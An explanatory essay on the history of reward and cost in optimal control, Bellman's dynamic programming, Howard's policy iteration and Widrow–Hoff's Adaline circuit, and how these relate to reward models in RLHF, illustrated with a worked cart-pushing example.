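# From Control Costs and Animal Learning to Reward Models Trained on Human Preferences

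## Costs, rewards and preferences: the terms and a small example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system for tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer with a single number. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the RLHF Book, takes the standard recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. In that recipe, the reward model learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the chatbot then trained on 31,000 prompts using the reward model's scores.

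*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open language model in eight stages, ending with RLHF. Several of the earlier stages used verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, for instance by running code against tests. For the last stage, the team took a ready-made reward model, had the chatbot answer 75,815 prompts from a public dataset, and trained the chatbot to raise the reward model's score, with a deduction for answers that ran too long. Nobody rated those answers, so any human judgement at this stage came through the reward model.

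The gains look large. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a second language model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, the win rate went from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. (The judge is a machine as well, so the figures show that one model's taste agrees with another's.)

Before training, Chang and colleagues ran the reward model over three public collections of answers that people had already compared. In each collection, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, with averages of 17.06 against 12.08 in the first, 9.60 against 2.95 in the second and −4.23 against −8.41 in the third. The average rejected answer in the first collection also scored 16 points higher than the average preferred answer in the third, but that difference is meaningless because the scores have no shared zero. The scores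 also have no upper limit and are noisy, so a higher score does not always go with a better answer.

So a chatbot is trained to increase a number that has no fixed zero and no upper limit. The idea of steering a system by one number is much older than chatbots, and the people who introduced it had quite different numbers in mind. A problem small enough to work out by hand shows the differences.

### A cart and two pushes

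A cart stands on a track at x = 10 and should be at 0. It gets two pushes. Each push moves it by an amount u, so the next position is x + u, and a negative u moves the cart towards 0 from where it stands. Being away from 0 is bad, and pushing takes effort. The total cost adds up both:

total cost = (sum of x² over the three positions) + (sum of u² over the two pushes)

Because distances and pushes are squared, large distances and hard pushes raise the cost disproportionately. The cost is 100 for a cart 10 away and 25 for a cart 5 away. Here are three ways to use the two pushes.

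| Run | Pushes | Positions | Cost of positions | Cost of pushes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6, −2 | 10, 4, 2 | 100 + 16 + 4 = 120 | 36 + 4 = 40 | 160 |
| B | −10, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 100 + 0 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 200 |
| C | 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | 300 |

Run A never gets the cart to 0, but its two pushes have the lowest total cost of any possible pair, because pushing harder would increase the effort cost more than it reduced the distance cost.

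This table illustrates most of the terms. The **state** is what one needs to know about the system now to work out what happens next; for the cart, that is its position. An **action** is a choice that changes the state, here a push. A **cost** is a number that a designer assigns to states and actions, to be made as small as possible. The **horizon** is the number of steps over which the costs add up, here two. When the next state and the cost depend only on the present state and action, the system is a Markov decision process. The cart is a very simple example, with no randomness.

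A **policy** is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Push the cart all the way back to 0" is a policy, and starting from 10 it produces run B. Unlike a fixed list of pushes, a policy takes into account where the cart is now. If wind moved the cart to 3 after the first push, the policy would pick a push of −3, while the list "−10, 0" would leave the cart at 3.

The horizon matters because an action that keeps costs low now can lead to higher costs later. Up to and including the first push, run C has cost only 100, against 136 for run A and 200 for run B, so someone who looked no further would leave the cart alone. After that push, run C adds another 200, run A adds 24 and run B adds nothing. This remainder is the **cost-to-go**, the expected sum of costs from now to the end of the horizon. It depends on the present state and on the policy from there on. "Expected" means averaged over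 chance outcomes, but the cart example involves no chance, so its cost-to-go is just the sum. Over very long horizons, later costs are often shrunk by a constant factor per step, called the discount factor, so that the sum stays finite. The cart example doesn't need a discount factor because it has only two pushes.

### Turning the sign round

A **reward** is a number that a learner receives after acting, and training raises the sum of these numbers over time. If each cost is counted as a negative reward, the three runs total −160, −200 and −300, so run A is still the best. The reward-to-go is the sum of rewards still to come, and a **value function** gives the expected reward-to-go from each state.

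Control engineers and computer scientists have long treated the two vocabularies as translations of each other. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) includes an eighteen-line glossary for readers who know only one of them, in which an agent is a controller, an action is a control, and the reward of a stage is the opposite of its cost. The lecture notes *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) describe reward and cost as "trivially equivalent".

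That is algebraically correct, since the run with the smallest cost also has the largest reward, and a procedure that finds one finds the other. But the algebra starts with a number we already have, and doesn't show how anyone obtained it or what would make it wrong.

A **preference** is a judgement that one option is better than another, and it doesn't require a number. Someone who watches films of the three runs may well prefer B to A because the cart gets home in B. Lambert gives a less clear-cut example, two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. We can ask a hundred people which poem is better, but there is no correct answer to check their responses against, as there would be if we asked who is president of the United States.

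A **utility** is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An order of preference alone does not determine these numbers, since 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 put the runs in the same order. In their book on the theory of games, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure the strength of a preference. For example, a person whose utility is exactly minus the cost of the cart's run is indifferent between run B for certain and a lottery that gives run A five times in seven and run C twice in seven, because the lottery's average cost is (5 × 160 + 2 × 300) / 7 = 200. Their theorem states that if someone's choices among such lotteries are consistent enough, a utility function exists that reproduces them all. Lambert writes that this theorem justifies, in theory, building numerical objectives from preferences. He adds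 that the people who compare chatbot answers may not satisfy its assumptions about preferences.

### Three readings of the number

In control engineering, a designer writes down the formula for the cost before anything moves. The cart's cost is a simpler version of the one that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce optimal control, where the squared distance from the target and the squared action each carry a weight "chosen by the designer". For the cart, both weights are 1. If the designer had weighted effort at 0.2, run B would have had the lowest cost, at 120 against 128 for run A. At a weight of 5, doing nothing would have had the lowest cost, at 300 against 320. No measurement of the cart could show which weight is correct, because the weights reflect what the designer wants. The lowest possible cost is zero, reached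 when the cart is at 0 and nobody is pushing it. Vernade and colleagues note that control theorists usually assume positive costs and let zero cost mark the target, so an engineer can tell when the cost can't go any lower.

A psychologist of learning would look at how the number changes the learner's behaviour. In psychology, **reinforcement** is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Lambert traces the word "reward" in computing to this research on animals, by way of Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner. When a food pellet follows a rat's press of a lever, the rat presses more. A program that learns to push the cart this way is never given the formula with the squares. It tries some pushes and receives −200, tries others and receives −160, and comes to make the later ones more often. The change of sign matters more here than it did in the algebra, since one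 may ask whether a learner that receives only negative numbers has received a reward at all. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard one, keep the word. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes their definition of the field as learning how to act so as to "maximise a numerical reward signal". A person still has to write the rule that produces the signal, and the learning program receives only the resulting numbers. In an example from Lambert's RLHF Book, a thermostat receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70 °F, a margin chosen by a person, and 0 otherwise.

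Scores can also be inferred from people's choices. Suppose many people watch the cart's runs in pairs and say each time which they prefer. Nobody has written a formula for their preferences, and they may have none in mind. An analyst then looks for scores that would account for their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 therefore fit a set of choices exactly as well as 103, 102 and 100, which is why the Amazon team could not compare scores across its three collections. A fitted score is also an estimate of what people would choose, so it can be wrong, especially for answers unlike any that people compared. A written cost, such as the cart's 160, cannot be wrong in this way because it is not an estimate. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language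 Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) consider it unclear why the model can turn comparisons into reward values at all, given how few of the possible answers people have compared.

### The claim to be tested

RLHF combines preferences, rewards and costs. A reward model learns from people's choices to score answers, and the chatbot receives that score as a consequence of its answer. An optimiser (the procedure that searches for a policy with a better score) then uses the score much as an engineer uses a cost. The terms from the cart example still apply, but in a simpler form. In Lambert's account, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the horizon is usually a single step, because the answer does not determine which prompt comes next. The discount factor drops out, and the trade-off between immediate and later costs, which made the cart's problem worth solving,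 mostly disappears.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, see a mismatch in this pipeline. They argue that RLHF took its optimisation methods from control theory, where success has a clear meaning, and applied them to human preferences, where it often has none. They add that RLHF inherited old assumptions along with these methods, such as that the same state and action always return the same number.

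Part of this is a claim about history, which can be checked against the original papers. They can show, for example, whether the methods came from control theory at all or from the study of animal learning, and whether Lambert and colleagues are right to trace "utility-to-go", their name for a running total of future utility, to a 1960 paper on analog circuits. The rest is a claim about kinds of number. A sceptic could reply that the optimiser uses only the number itself, so run A at −160 beats run B at −200 regardless of who supplied the figures or why. That reply is hard to fault for a cost that somebody wrote down, but it is weaker for a fitted score, because an optimiser that searches for the highest score will also find the answers that the reward model has overrated.

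## The control engineer's view: write down a cost and minimise it over a fixed horizon

In optimal control, a branch of control engineering, the designer supplies a cost and a mathematical model of the machine, then computes the policy with the lowest total cost. *Modern Control System Theory and Human Control Functions*, a mid-1960s report for NASA by Obermayer and Muckler, lists what the calculation needs: equations for how the state changes, the starting state, the controls that the machine allows, and a formula that turns a whole run into one number, which engineers called the performance index. For an aircraft, this number might combine the distance from the desired path, the fuel burnt, the time taken and the error at the end. Obermayer and Muckler write that much of the theory assumes the engineer can state all such trade-offs completely and in numbers.

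Much of control engineering doesn't need a cost. A car's cruise control holds a speed the driver sets, and its designer mainly worries about whether the speed settles. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) uses a walking robot to show where a cost helps. Nobody can say in advance where each limb should be at each moment, but a designer can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. The paper also reports that optimal control had recently received less attention than following a set path, which was easier to analyse and compute and gave more reliable controllers for many uses. So if RLHF took its methods from control theory, it took them from optimal control, which wasn't the branch most engineers relied on.

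### Why the errors are squared

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, had already used a squared cost like the cart's in wartime work on separating a signal from noise. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, date his filter largely to 1940 and to anti-aircraft radar, and add that military secrecy delayed its publication until 1949. Wiener judged an estimate by its mean-square error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. As with the cart, squaring makes large errors count disproportionately, and it also stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

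Engineers then applied the same criterion to steering. Rudolf Kalman, who gave the problem its standard solution in 1960, traced its modern form to "Wiener and Hall at about 1943". According to Bernhard and Deschamps, the state of the art before Kalman was a 1957 book by Newton and colleagues. Its methods described a machine by its response to sine waves of different frequencies and did not easily lead to efficient algorithms, especially for machines with several inputs. In 1959, Merriam solved a version with a fixed end and had the right equation, but in a form that is hard to recognise.

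Squaring the error also made the best control law easier to calculate. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (Kalman, 1960) notes that other measures of error lead to nothing new in theory, but that with them the best control law will almost always be non-linear and its calculation "may be completely impractical". With squares, the best push is a fixed fraction of the distance. This complicates the idea that a cost records what the designer wants, since designers also had good reason to choose a cost they could minimise in practice.

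### Bellman's recursion

In the summer of 1949, Richard Bellman, another American mathematician, became interested in decisions made in successive stages (Dreyfus, *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*). He published a short paper, *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, in August 1952. He gave a fuller statement in a 1953 address, published as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954).

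Bellman objected to the obvious method, which is to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare the totals. Suppose the cart can stand at any whole number from −10 to 10 and gets ten pushes, each a whole number in the same range. That allows 21¹⁰ sequences of pushes, about 17 trillion. Bellman pointed out that we need only a policy, not the complete sequence in advance. Finding the best policy for the cart means considering at most 21 pushes at each of 21 positions for each of ten steps, or at most 4,410 comparisons.

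The method rests on splitting the total. From any step onwards, the total cost is the cost of this step plus the cost of everything after it. The cost of this step depends only on the present state and action. Everything after it depends on the next state and on later actions, and in a Markov decision process it makes no difference how the system reached that next state. Whatever the present action is, then, the rest of the plan should be the cheapest one available from the state it leads to. If it weren't, one could swap in a cheaper ending and lower the total. Bellman called this the principle of optimality. What remains is to choose the present action:

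lowest cost-to-go now = minimum over present actions of (cost of this step + expected lowest cost-to-go from the next state)

In symbols, with x for the state, u for the action, x′ for the next state, c for the cost of a step and E for the average over chance outcomes:

Jₖ(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + E Jₖ₊₁(x′) ]

Here Jₖ(x) is the lowest possible cost-to-go from state x at step k. This equation, called the **Bellman equation**, defines each J in terms of the next one, so the calculation needs a starting point, which the fixed horizon provides. At the last step no actions are left to choose, so the cost-to-go is just the cost of the final state, and one works backward from there.

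Bellman's own version has a maximum where the control engineer has a minimum. He wrote of a "return" to make as large as possible, and in his basic formulation it depended only on the final state. One of his examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in a mine or breaks the machine for good. With x and y for the gold left in the two mines, p and q for the chances of success, and r and s for the fractions, the most gold one can expect is

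f(x, y) = max { p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)] }

Suppose both mines hold 100 units of gold. Anaconda yields a fifth of its gold with a 90 per cent chance of success, and Bonanza yields half with a 60 per cent chance. The next attempt is worth 18 units on average at Anaconda and 30 at Bonanza, so a short-sighted owner would start at Bonanza. Under the best policy, the owner chooses the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold to the chance of losing the machine. That ratio starts at 18 / 0.1 = 180 for Anaconda and 30 / 0.4 = 75 for Bonanza, and the policy begins with four turns at Anaconda. Bellman warned that a rule this simple fails in more complicated problems.

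Bellman's address does not support the word "solely" in Lambert and colleagues' statement that dynamic programming methods "were developed solely as optimal control techniques". He lists problems involving production lines, patients at a clinic, investment programmes for universities, the replacement of machinery and the stocks of department stores. He mentions the control of engineering systems in only one sentence, near the end, alongside economic systems, although one of his worked examples has the mathematical form of a control problem. Bellman, who founded the method, was also maximising, so the choice between maximising and minimising did not separate the fields at this point.

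### The cart, solved from the end

Solving the cart's problem with two pushes and x = 10 takes three steps. The cost-to-go at the final position is x², which we can write as P₂x² with P₂ = 1.

With one push left, the cost-to-go is x² for the present position, u² for the push and (x + u)² for the position it leads to. The sum is lowest where its slope with respect to u is zero:

2u + 2(x + u) = 0, so u = −0.5x

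Putting this push back into the sum gives x² + 0.25x² + 0.25x² = 1.5x², so P₁ = 1.5.

With two pushes left, the cost after the first push is the 1.5 times square just found. The sum is x² + u² + 1.5(x + u)², and

2u + 3(x + u) = 0, so u = −0.6x

The cost-to-go is x² + 0.36x² + 0.24x² = 1.6x², so P₀ = 1.6. Engineers call the fractions 0.6 and 0.5 the gains. We can now run the cart forward from 10.

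| Pushes left | P | Gain | Position | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 10 | −6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | – | 2 | – |

The minimum total cost is 1.6 × 100 = 160, which run A achieves. The calculation proves that run A is the best because each step took the minimum over every possible push, including fractional ones. The result is a policy, so it also covers the case where a gust of wind leaves the cart at 3. The best push is then −1.5, and the remaining cost is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5.

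The first gain is larger because an early push improves two later positions and the last push improves only one. With more pushes, the same algebra gives a rule for adding one step to the horizon:

new P = 1 + P / (1 + P)

The values start at 1 and continue 1.5, 1.6, 1.615, 1.6176. They approach the number that the rule leaves unchanged, which satisfies P² = P + 1 and is about 1.618, the golden ratio. The gain approaches 0.618. For a cart that starts at 10 and gets unlimited pushes, the total cost is 161.8, which is 1.8 more than with two pushes.

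Kalman proved that this settling down is general. The cart illustrates his argument. A longer horizon adds costs and never removes any, so P cannot fall as the horizon grows. Run B brings the cart to 0 with one push and leaves it there, for a total cost of 200 however long the horizon, so P cannot exceed 2. P must therefore approach a limit. Kalman called a machine completely controllable if some sequence of controls can bring it from any state to zero in finite time, and he proved that for such machines the problem has a solution even when the horizon is infinite.

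His main theorem, though, penalised only the errors, not the pushing. Under that index, run B is the best run for the cart because it brings the error to zero at once. The penalty on what he called "control energy" appears later, in a list of possible generalisations. So either A or B can be optimal under the same theory, depending on what the designer penalises.

The version with a penalty on effort and a fixed horizon is the linear-quadratic regulator, which Kalman treated fully in a companion paper of 1960. Linear means the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control, and quadratic means the cost is a sum of squares. Bernhard and Deschamps set out the solution for a machine with many state variables. P becomes a matrix (a table of numbers), and the designer's weight on the final state fixes its value at the end. The Riccati equation then gives P at every earlier time,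 as the rule for the new P did for the cart. The best control is always a gain times the state, and the total cost is a quadratic function of the starting state. Kalman also found that the equations for steering a machine and for estimating a noisy signal mirror each other, so Kalman and Bucy (1961) could apply results about control directly to Wiener's problem. The Apollo lunar programme used the new theory almost at once.

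### When there is no last step

A mail-order business has no final season from which to work backward, and its totals may be infinite. Even the cart, if nobody ever pushes it, costs 100 per step for ever. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite by multiplying a cost n steps ahead by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the cart that never moves costs 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 in total. The Bellman equation changes too. With an endless future ahead at every step, the step number no longer matters, and the same unknown function stands on both sides:

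J(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + γ E J(x′) ]

Value iteration starts from any guess for J, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the first guess matters less and less, and discounting makes a fixed end point unnecessary. The chapter *Dynamic Programming* in Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the equation with rewards and a maximum, rather than costs and a minimum, and turns it into the same kind of update rule.

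A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on expected costs as a 10 per cent chance that the process stops after each step. Bellman's mining machine had a chance like this built in. Discounting also changes which behaviour is best. The cart's long-run gain falls from 0.618 with no discounting to 0.588 with γ = 0.9 and 0.414 with γ = 0.5, because the benefits of a push come later than its cost.

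Discounting can also let a cart run away from 0, which is much worse than a gentle push. This can happen with a cart that doubles its distance from 0 at every step unless someone pushes it, with the same costs for distance and effort. At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy lets the distance grow by about 38 per cent at every step, for ever, because later costs hardly count. Kalman's index also contained a factor of this kind, and his guarantee that the machine would settle held only if later errors counted at least as much as earlier ones.

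When chance also plays a part, the standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a probability for each possible next state. In the 1950s, Ronald Howard used one to help the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company decide which customers should get a catalogue. According to Howard (2002), the model had about 50 states, and customers could move between them each season. The reward was the extra profit minus the cost of the catalogues, which the company could count in dollars, unlike the weights in the cart's cost. The probabilities came from the company's mechanical address system. The best policy differed from the one that made the most money immediately. Howard reports a predicted rise in profitability of a few per cent, worth several million dollars a year, and says that results from the full set of customers closely matched the model.

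Howard found that policy by value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer, and suspected there was a more direct way. About six months later he had **policy iteration**. It starts with any policy that has a finite total cost and calculates that policy's exact total cost from every state. Then, in each state, it picks the action that would be best if the old policy took over afterwards. These actions form a new policy, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

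For the endless cart without discounting, the policy "push all the way back" costs 2x². If the controller makes one push of its choice and then returns to that policy, the best choice is to push two thirds of the way back. Doing this at every step costs 1.625x². One more round of improvement gives a gain of 0.619 and a cost of 1.61804x², which agrees with the true minimum to four decimal places. The policy never gets worse from one round to the next, and with a finite number of states and actions the process must stop at the best policy.

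It is not entirely clear whether Bellman or Howard came first. Bellman's 1954 paper already recommends "approximation in policy space". When asked, Howard said he had not known of Bellman's ideas on this, but that his adviser might have. The two procedures also differ. Bellman computed the full return of only the first policy and then continued with value iteration, while Howard fully evaluated every new policy. Howard (1960) presented the method in a book, using a toymaker as the example because the work for Sears was confidential.

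### Limits that the field knew

Working backward requires a value for every state, and the number of states multiplies with each added variable. The whole-number cart has 21 positions. For a heavier cart that keeps rolling, the state must also include velocity, and 21 possible velocities make 441 states. A machine with six such variables has about 86 million. Sutton and colleagues use Bellman's name for this, the "curse of dimensionality". The linear-quadratic case avoids this problem because the cost-to-go is always quadratic, so six variables require only 21 different numbers in P.

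The designer also needs a model. Sutton and colleagues say that dynamic programming can find an optimal policy given "a complete and accurate model". Without one, they say, engineers usually estimated a model from data first (methods that learn the cost-to-go directly came later). Howard thought his project was feasible only because of the address system at Sears. Control based on a wrong model can be worse than no control. Suppose each push moves the cart four times as far as the designer believed. The policy with gains 0.6 and 0.5, which is provably optimal for the designer's model, then sends the cart from 10 to −14 and back to 14. The total cost is 577, compared with 300 for leaving the cart alone.

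The engineer also has to choose the weights. Obermayer and Muckler concede that an engineer "would normally have trouble defining such an index", though they think a theorist may reasonably expect the designer to say what optimal performance is. Engineers often choose some weights, compute the policy, watch a simulation and change the weights if they dislike the result. If the cart seems sluggish, lowering the weight on effort from 1 to 0.2 changes the best first push from −6 to about −8.5. If the motor runs hot, raising the weight to 5 weakens the push to about −2.7. All three pushes are provably optimal for their own weights.

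I think this habit weakens the contrast between a written cost and a human preference. An engineer who rejects a provably optimal run must be judging it by something other than the formula, which makes the formula more like a draft of what the engineer wants. Obermayer and Muckler also mention the reverse problem, inverse optimal control, which starts from behaviour and looks for a cost that would explain it.

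## Adaptive analog circuits: reducing a measured error by adjusting weights

Optimal control computes the best policy in advance, from a model of the machine and a formula for the cost. Around 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford University instead built a small circuit with adjustable settings, showed it examples and corrected the settings after each one. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) call the machine Adaline, for "adaptive linear". It was about the size of a lunch pail and sorted crude geometric patterns into classes. Lambert and colleagues trace "utility-to-go" to this paper, so it matters exactly what number the circuit was reducing.

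### Sixteen switches and seventeen gains

An operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, each of which sent +1 or −1 into the circuit. The circuit multiplied each signal by its own gain and added the results, much as the cart's best push was a gain times its position. (Widrow and Hoff also call the gains weights, but they are different from the weights a designer puts on the terms of a cost.) A seventeenth gain had a constant input of +1, so changing it raised or lowered the total for every pattern. The operator read the total on a meter, and the sign of the total determined which of two classes the pattern was put in.

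Another switch, the reference switch, set the desired output, +1 or −1. The meter could then show the error, the desired output minus the total. The operator changed all seventeen gains by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. Each change removed a seventeenth of the error, so the error was zero by the end of the round. The operator then moved on to the next pattern. Correcting for it usually made the fit to the previous pattern slightly worse, but after enough patterns the errors became small. Widrow and Hoff write that the routine is "purely mechanical" and requires no thought from the operator.

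Someone had to know the right answer for every training pattern but did not have to write a formula defining a T.

### The update rule

The rule follows from the squared error. Write s₀, s₁, …, sₙ for the inputs, with s₀ always +1, and a₀, a₁, …, aₙ for the gains. For a pattern with desired output d, the error is

e = d − (a₀s₀ + a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ)

Raising the gain aⱼ by a small amount changes e by −sⱼ times that amount. The slope of e² with respect to aⱼ is therefore −2e sⱼ. To reduce e², each gain should move against its slope:

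new aⱼ = aⱼ + 2k e sⱼ

Here k is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Every input is +1 or −1, so every gain moves by the same amount, either up or down. Each of the n + 1 gains changes the total by 2k e. If k is 1 / (2(n + 1)), the total changes by exactly e and the error disappears. With this k and seventeen gains, each gain moves by e/17, as in the operator's routine.

Mathematicians call this method steepest descent. Engineers came to call the one-pattern version the Widrow–Hoff rule or the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule.

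In a simple example, a circuit has only three gains, all starting at zero. The inputs are +1, +1 and −1, and the desired output is +1. The weighted sum of the inputs is 0, so the error is 1. Each gain moves by 1/3 in the direction of its input, to 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. The sum becomes 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the error falls to 0. The circuit then receives a second pattern, +1, −1 and −1, with desired output −1, and the two patterns alternate.

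| Step | Inputs | Desired output | Total before | Error | Gains after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.33 |
| 2 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0.33 | −1.33 | −0.11, 0.78, 0.11 |
| 3 | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.04, 0.93, −0.04 |
| 4 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 | −0.85 | −0.15 | −0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |

When the first pattern returns at step 3, its error is 0.44, so the second pattern's corrections have undone part of the correction made for the first. From step 2 onwards, each error is a third the size of the one before. The gains approach 0, 1 and 0. The circuit ends up copying the second input because it is the only one that differs between the two patterns and it always equals the desired output.

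Widrow and Hoff wanted to reduce the mean-square error, the average of e² over all the patterns. In the example, suppose the first and third gains are zero and the second is a. The mean-square error is then (1 − a)², a parabola with its lowest point at a = 1. With more gains, the error is still a sum of squares, so it forms a bowl in as many dimensions as there are gains. The bowl has no local minimum above its lowest point, so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck partway.

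Each pattern gives the operator only the slope of the error on that pattern, which is a noisy estimate of the slope of the average error. The noise partly cancels over many patterns. The advantage of using these estimates is that the circuit needs no memory of past patterns except the gains.

The mean-square error was itself a stand-in for what Widrow and Hoff wanted to minimize, the number of wrong classifications. A correct classification can have a larger squared error than a wrong one. When the desired output is +1, a total of 3 puts the pattern in the right class with a squared error of 4, while a total of −0.1 puts it in the wrong class with a squared error of only 1.21. But counting mistakes would have been a poor way to guide the knobs, because the count usually stays the same when a gain changes slightly, which leaves no slope to follow. Widrow and Hoff argue that the two measures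 fall together if the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero. In a footnote, they concede that settings with a nonzero average error might produce even fewer mistakes.

### Training on ten noisy patterns

To find out how much worse the machine did when it learned from few examples, Widrow and Hoff made 100 noisy patterns by drawing the letters X, T, C and J on a three-by-three grid and randomly changing 10 per cent of the squares. They trained the machine slowly on all 100 patterns, several times over, and the best setting they could find made 12 errors. They then set the gains back to zero, trained the machine on ten patterns picked at random and tested it on all 100. They did this four times, and the machine made 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors.

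They measured the loss as misadjustment, the number of extra errors divided by the minimum number. The first training gave (25 − 12) / 12, or 108 per cent. The other three gave 58, 67 and 133 per cent, and the average was 91.5 per cent. The theory predicted a misadjustment equal to the number of gains divided by the number of training patterns, which is 10 / 10, or 100 per cent. This corresponds to 24 errors, compared with the measured average of 23.

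The average agrees well, although there were only four trainings and one lost more than twice as much as another. Widrow and Hoff call the experiment typical and say that an extensive series of simulations supported their formulas. They advised using about five times as many patterns as inputs, for a misadjustment of 20 per cent.

A low misadjustment means only that the circuit is close to the best it can do, which may be poor. Widrow and Winter, in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, give an example of a task that a single Adaline cannot do, which is to answer +1 if its two inputs are the same and −1 if they differ. The totals for the two "same" patterns are a₀ + a₁ + a₂ and a₀ − a₁ − a₂. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2a₀, must be positive too. By the same argument, the two "different" patterns require a₀ to be negative. No setting works, and the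 squared error is lowest with all three gains at zero, where the circuit gives no answer. Solving the task takes several connected Adalines.

### A worker and a boss

Widrow had already developed a theory of such adjustments for a device that predicts the next value of a signal. In their summary of it, Widrow and Hoff divide the device into a "worker", which makes the predictions, and a "boss", which adjusts the worker. The boss tries a setting slightly higher and slightly lower, compares the mean-square errors and moves the setting in the direction that reduces the error. Measuring over more samples makes the comparison less noisy but slows the learning.

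In Adaline, the worker was the circuit that turned switch positions into a total, and the boss was the routine that the operator carried out by hand. Widrow and Hoff were working on an all-electronic replacement that stored the gains in magnetic cores. The boss's task was also simpler in Adaline, because the slope can be calculated directly from the error and the inputs, without trying nearby settings.

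The same division appears in RLHF, where the chatbot answers and the optimiser adjusts it. In both cases, the standard for a good result comes from outside the part that makes the adjustments. For Adaline, whoever set the reference switch chose that standard.

### Did utility-to-go begin here?

Lambert and colleagues write that utility-to-go came out of control theory, specifically work on analog circuits in 1960, and they cite Widrow and Hoff. Lambert repeats the claim and the citation in his online book.

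Utility-to-go, like cost-to-go, must add up a quantity over future steps, but Adaline's error covers only one pattern and is complete as soon as the operator reads the meter. The circuit's output doesn't affect which pattern comes next, so there are no later consequences to add. Widrow and Hoff average errors over many patterns, but the order of the patterns doesn't change that average.

Widrow's earlier papers don't support the claim either. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists two on the theory behind Adaline, one from 1959 and one from 1960, both with "Adaptive Sampled-Data Systems" in the title. In Widrow and Hoff's summary of this work, the device predicts a signal one sample ahead, and the next sample is the correct answer. The goal is again to reduce a mean-square error, with no running total of future errors.

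The closest passage in the 1960 report comes near the end, where Widrow and Hoff discuss machines that solve problems and play games. They describe a problem as a chain of decisions from a starting position to a goal. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could not follow every chain to its end, so it stopped after a number of moves and scored the position it had reached. Such a score serves some of the same purpose as a cost-to-go. But Widrow and Hoff credit it to Samuel, whose paper appeared in 1959, and propose Adaline for a different task, finding similar positions in a computer's memory.

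The attribution is therefore wrong. Bellman had published his recursion for total returns by 1954. Lambert and colleagues credit the idea to Widrow and Hoff, but a few paragraphs later they cite Bellman's 1957 work and Howard's 1960 work for recursive estimates of reward-to-go.

Adaline came out of control engineering. Widrow (1964), in *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, describes it as essentially an adaptive sampled-data system whose inputs and outputs take only a few fixed levels. But it is closest to the branch of control that follows a reference, because its desired output is a reference. Cost-to-go belongs to optimal control, which Sutton and colleagues treat as a separate branch. They also note that adaptive methods for following a reference were already well known.

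The circuits did contribute a way to learn from examples that takes little computation and needs no model of where the examples come from. Widrow and Winter reported in 1988 that the telecommunications industry used the LMS rule almost exclusively in modems. Engineers fit a reward model in the same general way, taking repeated small steps that reduce its error against human judgements. Psychologists arrived at nearly the same formula as the LMS rule for conditioning in animals, and computer scientists later extended it to predictions over time.

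### Where the desired output comes from

Widrow and Winter ask why anyone would build an adaptive circuit to produce a desired output they already have. They say this question has no general answer and work through examples instead.

An adaptive filter can help record a baby's heartbeat before birth. Electrodes on the mother's abdomen pick up both hearts, while electrodes on her chest pick up only hers. The filter receives the chest signal as its input and the abdominal signal as its desired output. Because the two hearts beat independently, the filter can learn to reproduce only the mother's part of the abdominal signal. The remaining error is the baby's heartbeat, so it should not be reduced to zero.

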